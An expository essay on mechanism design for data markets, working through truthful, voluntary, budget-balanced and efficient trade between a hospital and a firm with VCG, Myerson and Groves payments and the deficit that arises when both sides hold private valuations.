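# Why truthful and efficient trade in data fails when buyers and sellers both have private valuations

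## Data markets and the four properties wanted of them

A data market is any arrangement in which buyers and sellers exchange data, or products made from data such as query results and trained models, either directly or through an intermediary. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2024) gives roughly this definition and lists AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake and Dawex among the platforms that host such trades. Trade has lagged behind expectations. Microsoft closed its Azure DataMarket in March 2017 after seven years of poor performance, according to *Markets for data* (Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas), and *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) still describes data markets as insufficiently active.

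Some of the obstacles are legal or technical. Another is economic and has an exact mathematical form. A buyer knows what the data is worth to it, a seller knows what supplying the data costs it, and each can gain by misstating its own figure. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for people who hold private information and use it in their own interest.

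### A hospital and a firm

A hospital could share its patient records with a firm that would train a diagnostic model on them. In one such deal, Truveta (2026), a company that pools clinical records from US health systems, has announced a collaboration with Knit Health, which builds AI models of how clinicians behave.

The firm values the data because it improves the firm's model, which leads to better medical decisions that somebody will pay for. According to ASPE (2026), the policy research office of the US health department, health AI must train on high-quality data that reflects real conditions to be safe and reliable. Patient records are an obvious source. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) measures a buyer's value as the drop in validation loss, which is the model's error on held-out cases, after the model trains on the data.

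The hospital's cost has several parts. Somebody must collect and clean the records. Truveta, for example, takes in new records daily for 140 million patients, maps them to standard vocabularies and strips out identities. Sharing patient data also creates legal exposure over privacy. Dayton Children's Hospital faces a class action in which the plaintiffs allege that it let the vendor of a transcription tool use recordings of patient conversations to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital may also lose an advantage later by sharing records now. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems sharpen tech contracts as data becomes an asset*, hospital executives are weighing whether to let technology partners improve AI models with de-identified data or to keep that data as an asset for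 future deals. Fan and colleagues combine all these costs in one expression, a cost factor specific to each seller multiplied by a measure of how much it shares.

Neither side knows the other's valuation. The firm's value for the data depends on the data it already has, its engineers and its commercial plans, and it does not want the seller to know if that value is high. The hospital's cost depends on the state of its archives, its lawyers' view of the risk and the other offers it has. A platform that brokers the trade knows even less. The standard theory assumes that each party knows its own valuation, which is a strong assumption in this market because, as Zhang and colleagues note, buyers have no exact value for data in advance and sellers struggle to break down their costs.

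Suppose the records are worth $10 million to the firm and supplying them costs the hospital $2 million. A trade would then create $8 million in value.

### Mechanisms, reports and types

A *mechanism* is a rule, announced in advance, that turns the parties' messages into trades and payments. A party's *type* is its private information, so the firm's type is its value $v$ and the hospital's type is its cost $c$. A *report* is the type a party claims to have, which may be false. The *prior* is the probability distribution of types, and the theory usually assumes it is common knowledge among the parties and the designer.

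For one buyer and one seller, a mechanism consists of three functions of the reports: $x$, which is 1 if the trade happens and 0 if not; $p$, what the firm pays; and $r$, what the hospital receives. The firm ends up with $xv - p$ and the hospital with $r - xc$. These formulas rest on the standard assumption in this literature that both parties care only about expected money and value every dollar equally.

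### Truthfulness

An obvious rule is to trade at the midpoint of the two reports whenever the firm's exceeds the hospital's. With honest reports the price is 6 and each side gains 4. But if the hospital claims a cost of 8, the price rises to 9 and the hospital gains 7. Similarly, the firm can lower the price to 3 by claiming a value of 4 when the hospital is honest. If both misreport in this way, the reported value is below the reported cost, so they don't trade and the total gain of 8 is lost.

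A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if honesty is best for each party whatever the others report. For the firm, this means that for every true value $v$, every false report $v'$ and every report $c'$ by the hospital,

$$v\,x(v,c') - p(v,c') \;\ge\; v\,x(v',c') - p(v',c').$$

It is *Bayesian truthful* if the inequality holds on average over the hospital's types under the prior, assuming the hospital reports honestly. The hospital's conditions are the same as the firm's with the roles reversed.

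The Bayesian condition is easier to meet, because a trader who lies without knowing the other side's type risks losing the deal. But setting the price halfway between the two reported values can still violate it. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives an example in which a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, all with even odds. A seller who values it at $0 and says so sells for $10 or $50, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims $80, he loses the low-value buyer but sells to the other for $90, for an expected profit of $45.

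Myerson's corrected rule shows how the two kinds of truthfulness differ. A $0 seller and a $20 buyer trade at $20, and an $80 seller and a $100 buyer trade at $80, in both cases with probability 5/6. A $0 seller and a $100 buyer always trade, at $50. The $0 seller expects $33.33 whether he reports honestly or claims $80, so he has no reason to lie. But if he sees that the buyer has reported $100 before he reports, honesty brings him $50, while claiming $80 brings an expected 5/6 of $80, about $67. The rule is therefore Bayesian truthful but not dominant-strategy truthful, and it works only as long as the reports stay confidential.

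Dominant-strategy truthfulness therefore needs no agreement about the prior and still holds if information leaks, but far fewer rules satisfy it. An impossibility theorem is stronger when proved for Bayesian truthful rules, because these include every dominant-strategy truthful rule.

### Voluntary participation

No party should expect to lose by taking part. A regulator who forced the hospital to hand over its records for 1 would break this condition, since the hospital would lose 1. Economists also call the condition individual rationality, and its strength depends on when a party calculates its gain or loss.

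Under a subtler rule, the firm pays a non-refundable entry fee of 2, then may buy the records at 2 if the hospital's cost allows. In this example, the hospital's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 20, and the firm's value is equally likely to be 10 or 4. There is no sale when the cost is 20. The firm's net gain in each case is as follows.

| Firm's value | Hospital's cost is 2 | Hospital's cost is 20 | Average, once the firm knows its value |
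|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Participation is voluntary *ex post* if no honest party loses, whatever the reports are. The fee violates this condition because the firm sometimes pays 2 and gets nothing. Participation is voluntary *interim* if no party expects to lose once it knows its own type. A firm with value 10 does not expect to lose, but a firm with value 4 does, so it will stay away if it already knows its value. Participation is voluntary *ex ante* if no party expects to lose before it learns its type. The rule meets this condition, since the average gain is 0.5.

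Most negotiations start after the parties know roughly what the deal is worth to them, so interim participation is the natural requirement for a hospital and a firm. A rule that meets only the ex ante requirement works only if the parties are compelled to take part or sign a contract before they know their valuations. Ex ante participation suits some data markets. In *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), prices depend on the data itself, which is random, and buyers need only expect, before the data arrives, that they will not lose from the trade.

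### Budget balance

The platform should not have to subsidise trade, a property called budget balance. Budget balance is *weak* if the buyers' payments at least cover what the sellers receive, and *strong* if the two sums are equal. If the firm pays 7 and the hospital receives 5, balance is weak and the platform keeps 2. If the firm pays 6 and the hospital receives 6, balance is strong.

Here is a rule that breaks it. Whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, the firm pays the hospital's reported cost and the hospital receives the firm's reported value. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying, and every worthwhile trade happens. In the running case the firm pays 2, the hospital receives 10, and the platform must find 8, the whole of what the trade created. (These are VCG payments for two parties, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.)

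Papers also differ on whether the budget must balance for every set of reports or only on average. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) imposes balance at every pair of valuations, while *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) imposes it on average over the prior. The mean-estimation marketplace requires balance for every realisation of the data. The distinction matters because a small platform may not survive an occasional shortfall that one with reserves could absorb.

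With Bayesian truthfulness, interim participation and independent types, the choice turns out not to matter. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) states the general lemma: if some payments support a trading rule with weak balance on average, then other payments support the same rule with strong balance every time. For one buyer and one seller the construction takes a line. Let $P(v)$ be what a firm of value $v$ pays on average, $R(c)$ what a hospital of cost $c$ receives on average, and $\bar R$ the average of $R(c)$ over all costs. Let a single payment pass directly from firm to hospital:

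$$t(v,c) = P(v) + R(c) - \bar R.$$

On average, the firm still pays $P(v)$, and the hospital receives $R(c)$ plus a constant equal to the platform's former expected surplus, so neither has a new reason to lie or refuse to participate. The construction preserves only averages, so it does not extend to dominant-strategy truthfulness or ex post participation.

### Efficiency

A mechanism is efficient if it produces exactly the trades that maximise the *gains from trade*, the buyers' value minus the sellers' cost. For the hospital and the firm, that means they trade whenever $v > c$. The price does not affect the gains because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the trade creates a gain of 8 whether the price is 3 or 9.

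A posted price is the simplest rule that fails to be efficient. The platform announces a price of 5, and the records are sold if both sides accept. Nobody can gain by misstating a type, nobody has to trade at a loss, and the firm pays exactly what the hospital receives, as *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) notes of fixed prices in general. If the firm's value is 10 and the hospital's cost is 2, both accept and the outcome is efficient. If the cost is 6 instead, the hospital refuses and a gain of 4 is lost. If the cost is 2 but the value is 4, the firm refuses and a gain of 2 is lost. A different price would fix either case, but the platform has to choose the price before it knows the value and the cost.

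### Why direct reports suffice

In every rule above, each party states one number, whereas real traders haggle, bid in rounds, bluff and walk out. The *revelation principle* justifies this simplification. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a set of strategies such that nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. In a *direct* mechanism, each party just reports its type. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same outcome.

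A double auction shows why. The hospital names an asking price and the firm a bid, and if the bid is higher they trade at the midpoint. To get a better price, the hospital asks for more than its cost and the firm bids less than its value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) works out an equilibrium for costs and values that are equally likely to lie anywhere in a fixed range. If that range runs from 0 to 12, a hospital with cost $c$ up to 9 asks $\tfrac{2}{3}c + 3$, and a firm with value $v$ of 3 or more bids $\tfrac{2}{3}v + 1$. In the running case the ask is 4⅓, the bid is 7⅔ and the price is 6.

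The platform can do the shading instead. It collects a cost and a value, applies the two formulas, and runs the auction with the results. A hospital whose cost is 2 and reports it truthfully gets the same outcome as if it had asked 4⅓ in the original auction. If it falsely reports 5, it gets the same outcome as if it had asked 6⅓, which it could have done in the original auction but preferred not to. It therefore does best by reporting its true cost, and the trades and payments are the same as before. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* describes this as wrapping the old mechanism in an interface layer that plays for each party, and compares it to proxy bidding on eBay.

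The revelation principle makes impossibility results easier to prove, because showing that no honest direct mechanism can achieve an outcome is enough to show that no negotiation, auction or platform can. Its limits matter more for designing markets than for proving impossibility. The principle preserves one equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that traders will play it. The double auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and the Academy notes that in the worst of them all the gains from trade are lost. The principle also assumes that traders calculate perfectly.

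### How data differs from a car

Unlike a car dealer, a data seller still has the data after selling it, can sell it in parts, and cannot offer a test drive. Each of these differences changes which theorem applies.

Because data can be copied, the hospital keeps its records after it sells them, and can sell the same records to ten firms that use them at once. Economists call such a good non-rival. A single car is rival because only one buyer can have it. The hospital may bear much of the cost of its records only once, so the platform has to decide how several buyers should cover it.

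*Quantity.* The hospital can supply a tenth of its records, or a version with random noise added to protect patients, so Fan and colleagues let the amount traded vary continuously. Efficiency then depends on how much is traded as well as whether a trade happens. Suppose the firm values all the records at 10 and half of them at 8, and sharing them all costs the hospital 6, spread evenly across the records. Sharing everything creates a surplus of 4, while sharing half creates a surplus of 5.

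*Quality.* The firm cannot inspect the records fully without receiving them. Koutroumpis and colleagues class data as an experience good, whose value shows only in use, or even a credence good, whose quality stays hard to assess after use. Sellers may not know how good their data is, or whether they have the legal right to sell it. If only the hospital knows that a third of its diagnoses carry the wrong code, the firm's value of 10 depends on a fact the firm doesn't have, so the firm does not know its own value and cannot report it truthfully.

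## When only one side has private information

Suppose the platform knows that the records are worth 10 to the firm, and only the hospital's cost is private. The platform can offer the hospital 10 for the records. This is a posted price, so the hospital gains nothing by misreporting its cost. It accepts if its cost is below 10, which is exactly when a trade is worthwhile. The firm pays 10 and breaks even, and the platform passes the whole payment to the hospital. This rule is truthful, voluntary, budget-balanced and efficient.

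The same approach works when only the firm's value is private. If the platform knows that the hospital's cost is 2, it offers the firm the records at 2. The firm buys whenever its value is above 2, and the hospital recovers its cost.

In both cases the price equals the other side's known valuation, so the party with private information bears the full consequences of its choice and keeps the whole gain of 8. If both valuations are private, the platform has to base the price on one party's report, which gives that party a reason to misstate its valuation.

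### Paying sellers whose costs are private

With several sellers, the platform has to choose among them as well as set a price. Suppose two hospitals hold records that would serve the firm equally well, and having both is worth no more than having one. The platform knows that the firm's value is 10. The hospitals' costs are 2 and 6, and each hospital knows only its own. Buying from the lower-cost hospital is efficient and yields a gain of 8. But if the platform pays the hospital it chooses whatever that hospital asks, the lower-cost one would gain most by asking for just under 6.

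VCG payments remove this temptation by paying each seller its cost plus the amount it adds to the total gains. Without the cheaper hospital, the firm would buy from the other one and the gain would be 4 instead of 8. The cheaper hospital adds 4, so it receives 2 + 4 = 6, and the firm keeps the remaining 4. The more expensive hospital adds nothing and receives nothing.

In general, let $S$ be the set of sellers that maximises the gains according to the reports, $V(S)$ the buyer's value for their data, and $G_{-j}$ the largest gains possible without seller $j$. A seller $j$ in $S$ receives

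$$p_j = V(S) - \sum_{k \in S,\, k \neq j} c_k - G_{-j}.$$

After paying its true cost, seller $j$ is left with the total gains minus $G_{-j}$. Its report cannot change $G_{-j}$, so it wants the platform to choose the set with the largest true gains, which the platform will do if the seller reports honestly. This holds whatever the other sellers report, so the rule is dominant-strategy truthful.

Myerson's payment rule also covers sellers who can choose how much data to share. Fan and colleagues apply it to a model in which a platform chooses an allocation $W$, whose entries set how much of each seller's data each buyer receives. The platform knows each buyer's performance function $v_i(W)$. Seller $j$'s cost is its private cost factor $c_j$ times $f_j(W)$, which measures how much it shares. The platform picks the $W$ that maximises the buyers' total performance minus the sellers' reported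 costs. As a result, a seller that reports a higher cost never shares more.

To find the payments, fix the other sellers' reports and write $f(c)$ and $p(c)$ for what a seller shares and receives if it reports $c$. For two cost factors $c < c'$, a seller with cost $c$ must not gain by claiming $c'$, nor the other way round. Together these conditions give

$$c\,[f(c) - f(c')] \;\le\; p(c) - p(c') \;\le\; c'\,[f(c) - f(c')].$$

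As $c'$ approaches $c$, the two bounds meet. When a slightly higher report makes the seller share a little less, its payment must fall by exactly the cost it saves. Adding up these changes over all higher costs gives

$$p(c) = c f(c) + \int_c^\infty f(u)\,du + K.$$

The constant $K$ is what a seller receives if its cost is so high that it shares nothing, so voluntary participation requires $K \ge 0$. Setting $K = 0$ gives the Myerson payment, the smallest payment that covers every seller's cost and gives sellers no reason to misreport under the given rule for choosing data. The first term repays the seller's cost, and the integral is the seller's *information rent*, the surplus it must keep to report truthfully.

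For the two hospitals, $f$ is 1 for reports below 6 and 0 above, so the cheaper hospital again receives 2 + 4 = 6. In all-or-nothing sales like this one, *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design for Non-Monotone Submodular Objectives* (2019) notes that only one payment scheme is truthful and covers costs if unchosen sellers receive nothing.

The formula also applies when the firm values all the records at 10 and half of them at 8. If sharing everything costs a lone hospital $c$ and sharing half costs $c/2$, it is efficient to share all the records when $c$ is below 4, half when $c$ is between 4 and 16, and none when $c$ is above 16. A hospital with a cost of 6 shares half and receives 3 for its cost plus a rent of 5, which is half the difference between 6 and 16. The firm therefore pays 8 for records worth 8 to it, and the hospital, having no competitor, again takes the whole gain.

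VCG and Myerson payments agree in these examples. When a seller's reported cost rises slightly, the total reported gains fall at the rate $f$, because the platform had already chosen the best allocation. The integral therefore equals the gains at the seller's actual report minus the gains if it reported a prohibitive cost. VCG instead subtracts the gains without the seller. Fan and colleagues prove that the two payments are equal if $W$ is unconstrained. If $W$ is constrained, for example because the shares of a training mix must sum to one, the Myerson payment can be smaller.

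Both rules take a lot of computation. To apply VCG, the platform must retrain the model without each seller in turn, and to compute Myerson's integral, it must find the best allocation for a range of hypothetical costs. In *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization*, Deng, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) judge exact VCG computationally prohibitive in markets with thousands of sellers, so they convert fast approximate algorithms into truthful mechanisms.

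One of these algorithms handles sellers who arrive one at a time. It buys only if a seller's data adds more than twice the seller's cost in value, which amounts to offering each seller half the value its data would add. If the hospital with a cost of 6 arrives first, it refuses an offer of 5, and the hospital with a cost of 2 then accepts the same offer. Each offer is a posted price, so a seller gains nothing by lying about its cost.

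Deng and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for another, faster algorithm, called distorted greedy. It achieves at least roughly 63% of the best set's value, minus that set's full cost. If the best set is worth 10 and costs 2, the guaranteed gain is 4.3 out of a possible 8. If it costs 7, the formula gives a negative number, so no gain is guaranteed, although a gain of 3 is possible.

### Why data valuation scores make poor prices

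Machine learning researchers can score how much a dataset contributes to a model, and many have proposed using the scores as prices. The *leave-one-out* score is the drop in the model's performance when one seller's data is removed. *Data Shapley*, named after the Shapley value in cooperative game theory, averages the improvement from adding the seller's data to each combination of the other sellers' data.

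These scores measure value to the buyer, but truthful reporting requires changes in payment to follow the seller's cost. Suppose two hospitals each have a cost factor of 1. Sharing an amount $w$ costs a hospital its factor times $w^2/2$, and a total amount $Q$ is worth $12Q - Q^2/2$ to the firm. The efficient plan takes 4 from each hospital, which is worth 64 to the firm and leaves a total gain of 48 after costs. If the first hospital claims a factor of 0.5, the platform takes 6 from it and 3 from the other. The first hospital's results are as follows.

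| Payment rule | Payment if honest | Net gain if honest | Payment if it claims 0.5 | Net gain if it claims 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 16 | 36 | 18 |
| Shapley | 32 | 24 | 45 | 27 |
| VCG | 20 | 12 | 27 | 9 |

Under both scores, the hospital gains by understating its cost, but the total gain falls from 48 to 45. The lie makes the platform buy less from the other hospital, so the first hospital's data becomes scarcer and its score goes up. VCG payments cancel this benefit because they charge the first hospital for its effect on everyone else.

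Shapley payments also leave the firm with no gain from the trade, because they always add up to the full value of the data, here 64. Under VCG the firm pays 40 and keeps 24.

Fan and colleagues tested the scores in a simulated market where one buyer wants to estimate an average and three sellers hold samples. The platform weights the sellers' estimates to minimise the social cost, which is the buyer's squared error plus the sellers' reported costs. Under Shapley payments, one seller, whose true cost factor is 5, does best by reporting 8, which raises the social cost by 8%.

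Fan and colleagues' account of leave-one-out is inconsistent. They write that the seller reports 9, but the formula beside it uses a report of 6, with a 2% rise in social cost. The figure of 6 fits better, because social cost rises as a seller's report moves further above its true cost, so a report of 9 could not raise it by less than a report of 8 in the same market. With either figure, the seller overstates its cost, whereas the hospital in the table understated it. In further simulations, Fan and colleagues found that both rules can lead to errors in either direction.

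These losses are small, but they come from one seller lying while the others' reports stay fixed. The loss can be larger when the platform buys from only one of two interchangeable sellers and pays the winner its full contribution of 10. The hospital with a cost of 6 can then claim a cost of 1, win the sale and gain 4. The firm still gets its records, but the total gain is 4 instead of 8.

The scores are also flawed as prices because they depend on technical choices that have nothing to do with the seller. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that leave-one-out and Shapley scores were unstable across 12 common methods of filling in missing entries. A buyer who controls the preprocessing could use this to push prices down. The paper also warns that the scores may undervalue data from marginalised groups, whose records can look like outliers, and that sellers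 must hand over their data before they learn the price.

### What a buyer would rather pay

Myerson payments are the lowest truthful payments under a given rule for choosing data, and Fan and colleagues call them buyer-optimal in this sense. But a buyer who can also change the rule may do better by giving up some worthwhile trades.

Suppose a single hospital's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12, and the firm's known value is 10. The efficient offer is 10, but it leaves the firm with no gain. The firm does best by offering 5, which gives it a 5/12 chance of gaining 5, or about 2.1 on average. The hospital refuses that offer if its cost is between 5 and 10, so the average total gain from trade falls from about 4.2 to 3.1.

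Economists describe this calculation with *virtual costs*. A seller's virtual cost is $\psi(c) = c + F(c)/f(c)$, where $F(c)$ is the probability that a cost is at most $c$ and $f$ is now the density of costs. The added term is the extra rent that the buyer must leave to all sellers with lower costs if it also trades with a seller of cost $c$. In the example, $\psi(c) = 2c$, and the firm does best to buy only when $2c$ is below 10.

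Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, find the same distortion for a buyer of statistical samples. In their approximately optimal mechanism, the buyer purchases from a single seller, and the number of samples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\psi(c)}$, where $\psi(c)$ is the seller's virtual cost, instead of the efficient $1/\sqrt{c}$. If costs are spread evenly from 1 to 4, a seller with a cost of 4 has a virtual cost of 7, so the buyer takes about a quarter fewer samples than is efficient. A seller with a cost of 1 has a virtual cost of 1 and sells the efficient number.

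A buyer who wants efficiency may still lack the money to achieve it. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026) adds a cap on total payments to the usual requirements. If the firm has only 6 to spend on records worth 10 to it, the platform cannot offer the hospital more than 6. A hospital with a cost of 8 will then refuse, although the trade would create a surplus of 2.

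### When datasets are worth more together

In the examples so far, VCG never makes the buyer pay more than the data is worth. Deng and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the buyer's value has diminishing returns, meaning that a dataset adds less value when the buyer already has more data.

If seller $j$ drops out, the platform can keep the rest of the chosen set, so $G_{-j}$ is at least the gain from those remaining sellers. By the VCG formula, seller $j$ therefore receives at most $V(S) - V(S \setminus j)$, the value that would be lost without its data. With diminishing returns, these losses add up to at most $V(S)$. When the two hospitals share 4 each, losing either one's data reduces the value by 24. Each hospital receives 20, and the two losses add up to 48, less than the total value of 64.

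Fan and colleagues extend the result to several buyers with known performance functions. They divide each seller's payment among the buyers in proportion to how much each would lose without that seller's data, so the buyers' payments exactly cover what the sellers receive. No buyer then pays more for a dataset than it would lose without that dataset, and diminishing returns therefore ensure that no buyer loses overall.

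Data does not always have diminishing returns. One hospital may hold scans while another holds the pathology results for the same patients, and a firm training a diagnostic model needs both. Suppose the two datasets together are worth 10 to the firm and either alone is worth nothing. If the hospitals' costs are 2 and 3, trading both datasets would create a surplus of 5.

If either hospital were absent, there would be no gain, so each adds the full 5. VCG pays the first hospital 2 + 5 = 7 and the second 3 + 5 = 8. The total is 15 for data worth 10, so the firm will not take part unless someone else covers the remaining 5.

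No other dominant-strategy truthful rule can avoid this if it is efficient and costs up to 10 are possible. The second hospital's cost is 3, so an efficient rule buys from the first at any cost up to 7, and by the threshold argument the first must receive at least 7. Similarly, the second must receive at least 8. Fan and colleagues leave open whether some payment rule could protect buyers when data has increasing returns. For a single buyer, this example rules out any such rule that is truthful, efficient and free of subsidy.

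Requiring only Bayesian truthfulness does not help either. Suppose each hospital's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The argument that determined Myerson's payments also applies to a seller's average payment and average amount shared. A hospital with a cost of 10 never sells, so efficiency and interim participation require average payments at least as high as VCG's. The average shortfall is therefore at least 1.67, which is also the average gain from trade.

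*Beyond VCG*, a paper on hiring teams of suppliers, attributes the problem to monopoly. A supplier that belongs to every possible team can dictate its price. With the scans and the pathology results, both hospitals are in this position, and each can claim the whole gain. This overpayment isn't limited to VCG, since Archer proves in his thesis that in some natural cases every truthful mechanism must pay suppliers far more than their costs.

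If one owner held both datasets, the platform could offer it 10 for the pair, and every worthwhile trade would happen. With separate owners, the firm can offer each hospital 5 and buy only if both accept. Both accept when their costs are 2 and 3, but when the costs are 1 and 6, the second hospital refuses, even though a trade would create a gain of 3. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the two offers produce an average gain of 1.25, three quarters of the possible 1.67, without a subsidy.

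### Private buyers and costless sellers

Fan and colleagues' payment rule also requires the platform to know how much each buyer gains from data. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for a buyer with no history or one that wants to keep its performance function secret. They also prove that no rule can have all four properties without this knowledge. Even if a platform can measure how much a dataset reduces a model's error, it may not know what the reduction is worth in money.

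*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) assumes that only buyers have private valuations and that sellers have no costs. In its example, shops sell foot-traffic records to logistics companies, which use them to forecast demand. A company knows what a percentage point of accuracy is worth to it, but not which shops' records will help, so it submits a forecasting task and a bid per unit of accuracy. The platform trains the model, measures the improvement and charges for it. The company receives only the predictions, so it cannot copy or resell the records.

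The platform sets a price before each buyer arrives, using earlier buyers' bids. If the new buyer bids at least the price, the platform uses the data as it is. If the bid is lower, the platform degrades the data by adding noise or deleting part of it, and the damage grows with the gap. A buyer that bids $b$ pays

$$b\,g(b) - \int_0^b g(z)\,dz,$$

where $g(z)$ is the improvement in accuracy that a bid of $z$ would bring. This is the buyer's version of Myerson's payment, and the integral is the buyer's information rent.

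Suppose the price is 10, the full improvement counts as 1, and a lower bid brings a proportionate part of it. A buyer who values the full improvement at 6 and bids 6 gets an improvement of 0.6, which is worth 3.6 to it. It pays 1.8, so it keeps 1.8. If it bids 10, it gets the full improvement, worth 6, but pays 5 and keeps 1. If it bids 4, it keeps 1.6. The buyer does best by bidding its true value, and a buyer who does so never makes a loss.

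The marketplace does not maximise the gains from trade. Supplying clean data to this buyer would cost nothing, so degrading the data destroys 2.4 of value. Agarwal and colleagues instead want the platform's average revenue per buyer to approach what the best fixed price would have earned in hindsight, whatever sequence of buyers arrives. They also list efficiency as a goal, but by that they mean that the computation must run in a reasonable time as the number of sellers grows.

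If sellers had no costs, efficiency alone would be easy to achieve. The platform could charge the known cost, which is zero, and give every buyer clean data. Sellers would lose nothing by taking part, but they would also earn nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues use Shapley scores to divide the revenue among the sellers. This gives sellers no reason to lie about their costs, because they have none. Leave-one-out would not work here, because two sellers with identical data would each get zero, however valuable the data. But Shapley scores in this market reward copying. Two sellers with identical data each receive half the revenue, but if one of them lists a second copy, its share rises to two thirds. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also require that a seller not gain appreciably by replicating its data.

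Sellers have no costs in the model because it assumes that they already hold the data, cannot improve it, do not know what buyers will use it for and have no privacy concerns. Agarwal and colleagues argue that these assumptions fit many firms that collect data in the course of business and can anonymise it. They do not fit a hospital that must clean its records and faces lawsuits over them. Agarwal and colleagues leave privacy and the cost of acquiring data to future work.

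Later designs have begun to include these costs. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2026) models contributors who pay to collect data and a broker who sells the pooled result and pays the contributors from the revenue. A price of zero no longer works in such a market, and even a publicly known cost is hard to recover when many buyers with private values must share it.

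## When both sides have private information: the deficit

If the platform knows neither the firm's value of 10 nor the hospital's cost of 2, VCG payments still produce honest reports and the efficient trade, but they leave the platform 8 short. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that VCG runs such a deficit in two-sided markets generally.

A single price for both sides would avoid the loss but, like the midpoint rule, invite false reports. An efficient platform must make the trade whenever the reported gain is positive, so at a price of 6 the hospital could claim a cost of 8 and receive at least 8. The firm could likewise claim a value of 4 and pay at most 4. *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016), a paper on double auctions, uses this argument. A price of 10 would remove the hospital's incentive to misreport and a price of 2 would remove the firm's,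 but no price does both.

Leonid Hurwicz proved an early version of this conflict in 1972. He showed that when people exchange goods directly, with no outside source of money, no rule can make honesty everyone's best strategy, leave nobody worse off than without trade, and always reach an efficient outcome. A platform has more options because it can charge the two sides different amounts, add fees or accept a loss. The proof below covers all these options and gives the size of the loss. It assumes dominant-strategy truthfulness and ex post participation.

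### Efficiency and truthfulness fix the payments

When the hospital's report is fixed at $c$, the firm's report affects only whether the trade happens and what the firm pays. All reports that lead to a trade must cost the firm the same amount, since otherwise it would pick the cheapest. All reports that lead to no trade must also share a single cost, $h_b(c)$, a fee the firm cannot avoid. The extra amount the firm pays if the trade happens is its effective price, and it wants the trade whenever its value is above that price.

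Efficiency determines the price. Suppose the hospital's cost is 2 and the effective price is 3. A firm with a value of 2.5 should get the records, but it would do better to claim a value below 2 and avoid the trade. If the effective price is 1, a firm with a value of 1.5 would exaggerate to get records that cost 2 to supply. Only a price equal to the hospital's cost works. By the same reasoning, the hospital must receive the firm's value when it sells, less a fee $h_s(v)$ that depends only on the firm's report. With $p$ for what the firm pays, $r$ for what the hospital receives, and $x$ equal to 1 if they trade and 0 if not,

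$$p(v,c) = c\,x(v,c) + h_b(c), \qquad r(v,c) = v\,x(v,c) - h_s(v).$$

These are *Groves payments*. The general version works for any number of parties and any set of possible outcomes. Each party receives the total value that the others report for the chosen outcome, where a seller's value is the negative of its cost, and pays a fee that depends only on the others' reports. Each party therefore ends up with the total gains from trade minus its fee, so it wants the platform to maximise those gains. In VCG, a party's fee is the gain the others could make without it. A lone buyer and a lone seller can't gain anything without each other, so both VCG fees are zero.

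Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every efficient and dominant-strategy truthful rule uses Groves payments. Their proof relies on a very large set of possible valuations, such as all continuous ones. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that Groves payments are usually still the only option when a platform can rule out some valuations.

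His argument is easiest to see when the amount of data can vary. Suppose the hospital can supply any quantity $q$ at a cost of 2 per unit, and the firm values it at $\theta q - q^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the firm's private type. The efficient quantity is $\theta - 2$. A firm with $\theta = 10$ gets 8 units, which are worth 48 to it and cost the hospital 16, so the total gain is 32. Under Groves payments with no fee, the firm pays 16 and keeps the entire gain.

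Suppose the platform adds a charge of 0.5 for each unit of $\theta$ that the firm reports, to raise money. If the firm claims 9.5, the total gain falls by 0.125 and the charge falls by 0.25, so the firm profits by lying. The total gain is highest when the firm is honest, so a small lie barely reduces it, but a charge that rises with the report falls in proportion to the lie.

Let $G(m,\theta)$ be the total gain if the firm reports $m$ and its true type is $\theta$, and let $g(m)$ be any payment to the firm on top of the Groves payment. Efficiency means that $G(m,\theta)$ is largest at $m = \theta$. Truthfulness means that $G(m,\theta) + g(m)$ is also largest at $m = \theta$. If $G$ and $g$ are differentiable in $m$, then $G$ and $G + g$ both have a slope of zero there, so $g$ does too. Since this holds for every type, $g$ is constant, and the firm's payment can differ from a Groves payment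 only by an amount that does not depend on its report. Holmström's full proof does not assume that $g$ is differentiable.

The proof works if any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other without passing through an impossible one. Holmström calls such a set *smoothly connected*. Convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members, are smoothly connected. A hospital's possible costs form a convex set if each one is a known function of the data shared, multiplied by a private factor that can lie anywhere in an interval. The set of all value functions with smoothly diminishing returns is also convex. A party could therefore tell the platform a good deal about the shape of its valuation without making any new payment rule possible.

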